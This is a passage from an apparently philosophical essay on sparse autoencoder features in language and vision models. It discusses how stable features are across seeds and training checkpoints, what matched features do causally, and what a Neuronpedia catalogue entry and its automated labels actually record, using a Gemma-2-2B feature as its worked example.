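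In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. Each SAE had 16,384 features and was trained on the same activations in the same order, so the SAEs differed only in their initial weights. For each feature of one SAE, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 per cent of them. Of the features, 52 per cent were *stable*, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent were *unstable*, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

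The unstable features had less effect on the model. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and the like. To compensate for their rarity, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable ones still harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features at first, but that share levelled off at about 8 per cent, even after ten billion tokens.

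Although the unstable features didn't reappear one by one, together they occupied much the same part of the space in every SAE. A handful of vectors in a plane shows how this is possible. The three vectors *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃ from earlier are 120 degrees apart. If we turn them all by 60 degrees, we get

*h*₁ = (0.5, 0.87), *h*₂ = (−1, 0), *h*₃ = (0.5, −0.87).

Each new vector is 60 degrees from the nearest old one, so the best cosine is 0.5 and none of them match. But both sets can produce every activation in the plane. For instance, (1, 0) is *g*₁ in the first set and *h*₁ + *h*₃ in the second. The first set represents this activation more sparsely, while the second is sparser for (0.5, 0.87). If activations point in every direction of the plane equally often, neither set has an overall advantage, and the outcome will depend on the seed.

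To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known vectors. They confined 20 to a single plane and let the other 80 point anywhere. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, whereas features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers note that this shows how instability can arise, but doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

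How many features recur also depends on how the SAEs are trained. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model. They used a stricter test, counting a feature as shared only if both its decoder vector and its encoder vector, which determines the feature's strength on each input, had a match. Under 2 per cent of the live features were common to three seeds. Adding a penalty on large weights raised this to about 35 per cent, but most of the features died. In one comparison, 1,699 of 16,384 remained alive. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly reduces the dictionary to a better size, and that a smaller dictionary trained without it would learn similar features.

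### Whether a matched feature does the same thing

Features with the same decoder vector can be active on different inputs, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compares what matched features do. Li used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn an image into one vector for each patch. He *ablated* a feature by subtracting everything it contributes to a layer and running the later layers on what remained. Then he ablated its closest counterpart from an SAE with another seed and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

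Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings. He called a match strong if the cosine between the decoder vectors and the cosine between the encoder vectors both exceeded 0.7.

| Model and layer | Strong matches | Pairs that passed | Share of all 2,560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 512 | 304 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 2,016 | 1,790 | 70% |

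These shares are far above chance. When Li shuffled the matches among trained features, none of 4,608 pairs passed. No weak match passed in any of the three settings, and at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 strong matches also failed.

A formula that Li gives for the difference between two features' contributions to the layer explains some of these failures. Relative to the squared size of the first contribution, the squared difference is

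1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*,

where *c* is the cosine between the decoder vectors, *ρ* measures how closely the features' strengths agree across inputs, and *r* is the overall size of the second feature's strengths divided by that of the first. Suppose two features point in exactly the same direction and are equally strong overall, so *c* and *r* are both 1, but *ρ* is 0.8. The result is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, which is more than the 0.25 that corresponds to half the size. As a check, Li copied each SAE and gave every decoder vector another feature's encoder vector. All the directions still matched perfectly, but none of 640 pairs passed.

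Counting a pair as a pass when this number was at most 0.25 misclassified only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. One error persisted on new images. The two features contributed nearly the same vectors to the layer, with a difference of 0.178 by the formula, but the corresponding difference between their effects on the output was 0.451. Even close agreement at one layer therefore doesn't guarantee the same causal profile. All these results concern image models, and Li chose the tolerance himself. With stricter or looser tolerances, the share for layer 6 of DINOv2 ranges from 7.5 to 16.3 per cent.

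### The same network earlier in training

A different seed changes only the dictionary, but Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, followed features while the network itself was learning. They used copies of two language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, saved at seven points in a training run of 143,000 steps. They trained a separate SAE on each of four layers at each point. To count a feature as the continuation of one in the SAE from the previous point, they required the two features' strengths on the same 20,000 tokens to have a correlation of at least 0.5.

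Most features didn't last. The researchers focused on about 50 features in each model, which they call *carriers*, that they could trace through at least four of the six copies saved after the start of training. By step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, 73 per cent of the carriers in the smaller model and 59 per cent in the larger one already existed. About a third were weakly active in the random network before training.

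At step 1,000, the carriers already responded to much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their decoder vectors were almost unrelated to their final ones and settled only gradually over the rest of the run. Stecher and colleagues put the decoder vectors from step 1,000 into the SAEs of the finished model and compared the result with removing the carriers altogether. The figures below are the increases in the model's prediction error, in nats. An increase of 0.90 nats means the probability the model assigns to the correct next token typically falls to about 41 per cent of what it was.

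| Change to all the carriers at once | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Removing them | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Restoring their decoder vectors from step 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Restoring their encoder vectors from step 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

A carrier with its early decoder vector was thus no more use to the finished model than no carrier at all.

Most carriers have existed since the first 1 per cent of training if a feature is defined by what it responds to, but hardly any have if it is defined by its direction. The definition used here requires both a direction and a strength on each input, so strictly speaking the early and late features are different. But these experiments support defining features by their responses less than they seem to, because Stecher and colleagues used responses to decide which features to treat as the same. If a feature had kept its direction and started responding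 to other words, they would have recorded one feature disappearing and another appearing, so the stability of the responses is partly a result of the method.

The directions could also have changed because training gradually rotated the whole residual stream, together with the weights that read it. This could happen without changing anything important, since every inner product among the carriers could stay the same. The early decoder vectors would still look unrelated to the final ones, and they would fail in the finished model because its weights had rotated. In the earlier example, a similar mismatch between the stream and the weights changed a neuron's input from 5 to −5. To test whether the geometric profiles changed, researchers would have to compare the carriers' Gram matrix at step 1,000 with the one at the end. It would also help to know whether each carrier had the same effect on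 the early model's output as on the final model's.

### Dictionary, degree or subspace

One could conclude from these experiments that a geometric profile is a property of the dictionary, not of the network. Training a new SAE may change every inner product between features without changing any weight or activation in the network. Conversely, the two sets of vectors in the plane have no vector in common, but they have the same Gram matrix because one set is a rotation of the other. Having the same inner products with neighbouring features is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for features in two dictionaries to be the same.

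We can avoid this by measuring a feature against the network's own weights and word vectors. In the earlier example, *f*₂ adds 1.1 to the score of "umbrella" wherever the SAE puts *f*₃. Chakravartty's emphasis on potential relations also suggested this approach. But not everything about an SAE's features is an artefact of the SAE. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although automatic labelling could still produce plausible descriptions of the rest. So the stability they found in the trained model depends on something the model had learned.

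When the network itself changes, measuring features against it doesn't help, and it seems better to treat sameness as a matter of degree. Chakravartty does this for scientific terms. For him, "oxygen" and "dephlogisticated air" refer to the same thing if the two theories describe *sufficiently similar* sets of well-detected properties, which is a matter of judgement. He warns that too loose a standard makes continuity trivial and too strict a standard makes it unattainable, and he doesn't expect any general formula to settle every case.

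If we compare features by similarity, "the same feature" no longer expresses identity, as the vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees showed. We also have to say in what respect the features are similar, as Fodor and Lepore insist. Someone who wants to edit a model needs features with similar effects, whereas someone tracing its development may care more about what the features respond to. I think we can accept these drawbacks. Once we know how similar two features are in direction, responses and effects, it is hard to see what further fact could make them really the same or really different. None of the candidates we have considered for a hidden nature would do so, though an epistemic structural realist might say that some hidden nature determines whether they are the same.

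Some of the unstable features may instead be a sign that we have chosen the wrong unit. If different seeds select different vectors from the same subspace, then the real unit is the subspace, and no set of vectors within it is more real than another. Treating the subspace as the unit works well for a single plane. But the unstable features of GPT-2 effectively occupied between 59 and 65 per cent as many dimensions as the layer has, which is far too large a region to be a useful unit. We would have to divide it into smaller pieces, and the same question would arise about them. The proposal is also unnecessary for the stable features, which reappear individually.

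Subspaces also leave out the strengths of features, because they contain only directions. Li tried to reproduce each ablation with a single counterpart, and also with the best weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE. If the two SAEs had differed only in their choice of axes, and strengths simply added up, the combination should have worked in many of the cases where a single counterpart failed. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 weak matches, of which at most 11 passed. Strengths don't simply add up, because an SAE sets negative ones to zero. Two dictionaries can therefore span the same subspace and still divide the inputs among their features differently.

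## What a feature catalogue records

Researchers who train SAEs often publish their dictionaries with a page for each feature. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts such pages and lets visitors search more than 50 million features and other vectors. If a feature is only its relational profile, a page that lists its relations should describe it well. How well an actual page describes a feature depends on which relations it lists and what else it includes.

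### One entry, field by field

Feature 2279 belongs to a dictionary of 16,384 features that Google DeepMind trained on layer 16 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Each activation at that layer consists of 2,304 numbers. The fields below come from the feature's page on Neuronpedia and the SAE's published file.

| Field | Entry for feature 2279 | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 2279 | A name |
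| Decoder vector | 2,304 numbers, in the published file | Coordinates |
| Nearest neighbours | The features with the highest cosine similarity | Geometric relations |
| Top activations | The passages on which the feature is strongest | Anchored relations to inputs |
| Output words | Ten highest, from "PositiveButton" (0.93) to "NEGATIVE" (0.73), and ten lowest, starting with "onItemClick" (−0.59) | Anchored relations to outputs |
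| Frequency | Active on 0.322% of tokens | An anchored relation to a body of text |
| Labels | Three, the shortest being "positive" | Interpretation |

Shuffling the dictionary would change a feature's index but nothing else. For some dictionaries, Neuronpedia also lists a few coordinates. Its page for feature 195 of a GPT-2 dictionary shows the three neurons with the largest coordinates. The top value is 0.12, which is 0.5 per cent of the summed absolute values of all 768 coordinates. That is only about four times an equal share, so the feature is spread over many neurons.

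How often a feature is active depends on the texts. The page for feature 2279 uses 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens, so the feature was active on roughly 15,000 tokens. It would probably be active more often in a collection of medical test results.

The scores of the output words are inner products between the decoder vector and the words' vectors, like the 1.1 that *f*₂ added to the score of "umbrella". These scores give the feature's direct effect on the output. But nine more layers read the stream after layer 16, and the page doesn't list the neurons or attention heads that respond to the feature, or the components that produce it. Most of the causal profile is therefore missing. Visitors can investigate some of it themselves. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, they can test any feature on their own text and use a tool to amplify features while a model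 writes.

### Whether a list of relations describes a structure

A structuralist can defend catalogues by pointing out that, apart from its label and coordinates, an entry consists of the feature's relations to words, texts and other features. A gazetteer might similarly locate a town by its distances from other towns. People can compile such entries without believing that features have hidden natures.

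One objection is that the entry contains only a small sample of these relations. Each of the twenty listed scores gives one linear equation for the 2,304 coordinates of the decoder vector, and every other word has a score between −0.47 and 0.73. Many different vectors meet these conditions. The passages are also a biased sample, because they are the ones on which the feature is strongest, and the feature may respond to something different when it is only weakly active.

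This objection applies more to the page than to the catalogue. The decoder vectors are public, so anyone can calculate the missing scores, along with the cosine for each of the 134 million pairs of features in the dictionary.

Recovering how the features work together is harder. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* illustrates the problem with an experiment on mice. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity in a motor area of each brain hemisphere predicts the movement. A catalogue of brain areas could record this for each side. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the patterns didn't recover before the movement was due. Each side can apparently restore the other, which we couldn't learn from separate entries for the two. For feature 2279, the corresponding facts would include which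 features in layer 17 become active because of it, and whether others compensate when someone removes it. A list of features without such relations leaves out much of the structure, even if every entry is accurate.

The compilers of catalogues may not think of them as records of structure. The guide on Neuronpedia describes a feature as a "thing that the model knows", which is a claim about content. Culcu's survey found no structural realism, but it provides little evidence either way. It had one reader and covered five of the 27 papers that the search produced. Culcu chose those five partly because one person could follow them without specialist knowledge. All five date from 2020 or earlier, before researchers began training SAEs on language models. Even a random sample of five would be weak evidence, since it would contain no structural realist papers about one time in twenty if 45 per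 cent of all papers in the field were structural realist.

### What a label adds

Language models wrote all three labels for feature 2279: "phrases related to positive qualities or experiences", "'positive' and related terms", and "positive". The first label came from a method that OpenAI devised for single neurons, in which GPT-4o-mini received passages and the feature's strength on each token. According to the settings on Neuronpedia, the labelling model for the other two received 24 tokens around the point of highest activity and the top ten output words. A revised version of OpenAI's method, which Neuronpedia dates to May 2025, also includes the output words and discourages openings like "phrases related to".

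The output words don't fit the first label very well. "PositiveButton" is part of a command that adds a confirming button to a dialog box in Android. The list also includes "(+)", "negatives", "Negatives" and "NEGATIVE". These words suggest "positive" as the opposite of "negative", as in a test result, more than pleasant experiences. A feature of the larger model Gemma-2-9B fits the first label better. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports that its top output words include "favorable", "triumphant" and "prosperous". Someone who saw only the label "positive" couldn't tell the two features apart.

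The output words aren't conclusive evidence, though. "Positives" and "negatives" occur in similar sentences, so their vectors may be similar too, and any feature that raises one word's score will tend to raise the other's. Feature 2279 might also respond to pleasant experiences and still promote the word "positives". In that case the first label would correctly describe the feature's inputs but give no information about its outputs.

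*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found this weakness in labelling methods generally. Labels based on activating passages often failed to capture what a feature does to the output, and labels based on both the passages and the output did best. On Neuronpedia, the GPT-2 feature whose largest coordinate is 0.12 is labelled "JavaScript code snippets for creating image galleries", but its top output words include "2017", "UK" and "Corbyn". In other entries, the label and the output words are more consistent. A feature in layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B is labelled "URLs or website references in the text", and all ten of its top output words are versions of "www".

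Labels can also misdescribe which inputs activate a feature. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a feature that seems to respond to words starting with "s" but doesn't activate on "short", which has its own feature in the SAE. If the decoder vector for the "short" feature includes the direction for "starts with s", the SAE can reconstruct the activation with one feature instead of two, which makes the representation sparser. Someone who labels the first feature "words starting with s" after reading only the passages that activate it most strongly won't notice the exceptions.

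It is hard to say how common bad labels are. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that Neuronpedia labels vary substantially in reliability. Before using any labels, they had a language model score whether each feature's passages share a coherent pattern, how specific the label is, and how consistently the passages support it.

The usual tests may also be too easy. If a feature is labelled "stop" and the counterexamples are random passages, few of them will contain "stop", so the label will probably pass even if the feature is active only on "don't stop". EleutherAI, a research group, therefore proposed testing labels on passages that activate the feature's nearest neighbours, meaning the features whose decoder vectors have the highest cosine similarity with its own. A label passes only if it distinguishes the feature from these neighbours.

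Meng and colleagues also provide some evidence that labels can reflect structure. They added a feature's decoder vector to a language model's activations and trained the later layers to write the feature's label. They trained and tested it only on labels that the judging model had scored highly enough. On 1,000 new features that met the strictest standard, their best model agreed with the existing label 56 per cent of the time. The smallest model agreed only 4 to 7 per cent of the time when reading a late layer. The existing labels could be wrong, so agreement isn't the same as accuracy. Still, the model received only the vector and no activating passages, so when the network that reads it is available, a feature's direction contains a good deal of what people put in its label.

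### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

If labels describe what a network has learned, they should work much less well for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

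- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with random numbers in place of its weights, drawn with the same mean and variance as the originals, either with or without the trained word vectors;
- a control, which was the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of every word.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE, and a language model labelled each feature based on passages that activated it. They then gave the model passages with certain tokens marked, and it used the label to predict whether the feature was active on those tokens. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

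For the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the control stayed near 0.5. The random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low. This fits an earlier finding by Trenton Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers.

The labels for random networks may have been true. A random network with fixed word vectors gives "rain" the same vector every time, and its layers can pass on some trace of that vector, so a label saying that a feature is active on "rain" can be correct. The control removed this consistency, and the scores fell to chance. The test therefore measures only how a feature relates to inputs. Most theories of content also require that later layers use the feature, which the test doesn't measure.

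Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased from layer to layer, as we would expect if later features are more abstract. In random networks it tended to be lower and didn't increase in this way, because the features mostly responded to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues don't deny that SAEs find more in trained networks. They first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the later title makes it clearer that the problem is with the metrics.

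Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and made part of the SAE random instead. In one version, each decoder vector had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Labels for this SAE scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary one. It also worked about as well as the ordinary SAE for changing one fact in a model, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as which language people speak there.

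This version is less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with 2,304 dimensions, so this leaves a lot of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder vectors completely, the score for changing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

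Individual labels can be more informative than average scores. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the text of feature labels and asked it to predict which features would reappear in SAEs trained with other seeds. It was right 88 per cent of the time. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the labels for unstable features but only 11 per cent of those for stable ones.

### The example entry rewritten

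A structural realist who accepts concrete structure would want the entry to include more relations and to keep the interpretation separate. Liu and Deng show how to calculate several of the missing relations from the weights. They describe a feature by both its encoder and decoder vectors, and they calculate how it affects attention heads in the next layer. A head draws on earlier tokens according to how well their *key* vectors match the *query* vector at the current token, and a feature can change either vector.

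Liu and Deng's results suggest that output words are a good guide for only some features. In Gemma-2-2B, about 24 per cent of features had top output words that formed a coherent group, though this figure depends on the thresholds they chose. They removed 100 such features per layer from two other models. In 88 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, removing the feature changed the score of its top word more than removing a comparable feature without a coherent group did. Catalogue entries for features without such a group have to rely more on other effects.

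With these additions, the entry for feature 2279 might look like this:

- *Name:* feature 2279 in a dictionary of 16,384 for layer 16 of Gemma-2-2B. The number has no significance.
- *Geometry:* its cosine with each of the other 16,383 decoder vectors, with the coordinates supplied only as a means of calculating them.
- *Inputs:* the encoder vector and the threshold above which the feature becomes active; a frequency of 0.322 per cent in a named collection of 4.7 million tokens; and passages from the whole range of strengths, including some that activate its nearest neighbours but not the feature itself.
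- *Direct effect on words:* each unit of strength adds 0.74 to 0.93 to the scores of seven tokens related to "positive", and 0.73 to 0.77 to those of three forms of "negative". The scores of all other words are in a linked file.
- *Causes and other effects:* the earlier components that activate it, the queries, keys and neurons it changes, the later features it activates, and the change in the model's output when someone removes it from specified texts.
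- *Hypothesis:* the feature represents the contrast between positive and negative results or signs, and not pleasant experiences.

Russell would have to delete the words, the texts and the names of the operations as well. That would leave only a pattern of numbers, which is open to Newman's objection.

The hypothesis goes beyond the relations listed above it, but the rewritten entry makes it easier to test. A researcher could remove the feature while the model continues "The test result came back" and "We had a lovely holiday". If the second continuation changed as much as the first, the hypothesis would probably be wrong, even if the rest of the entry was correct.
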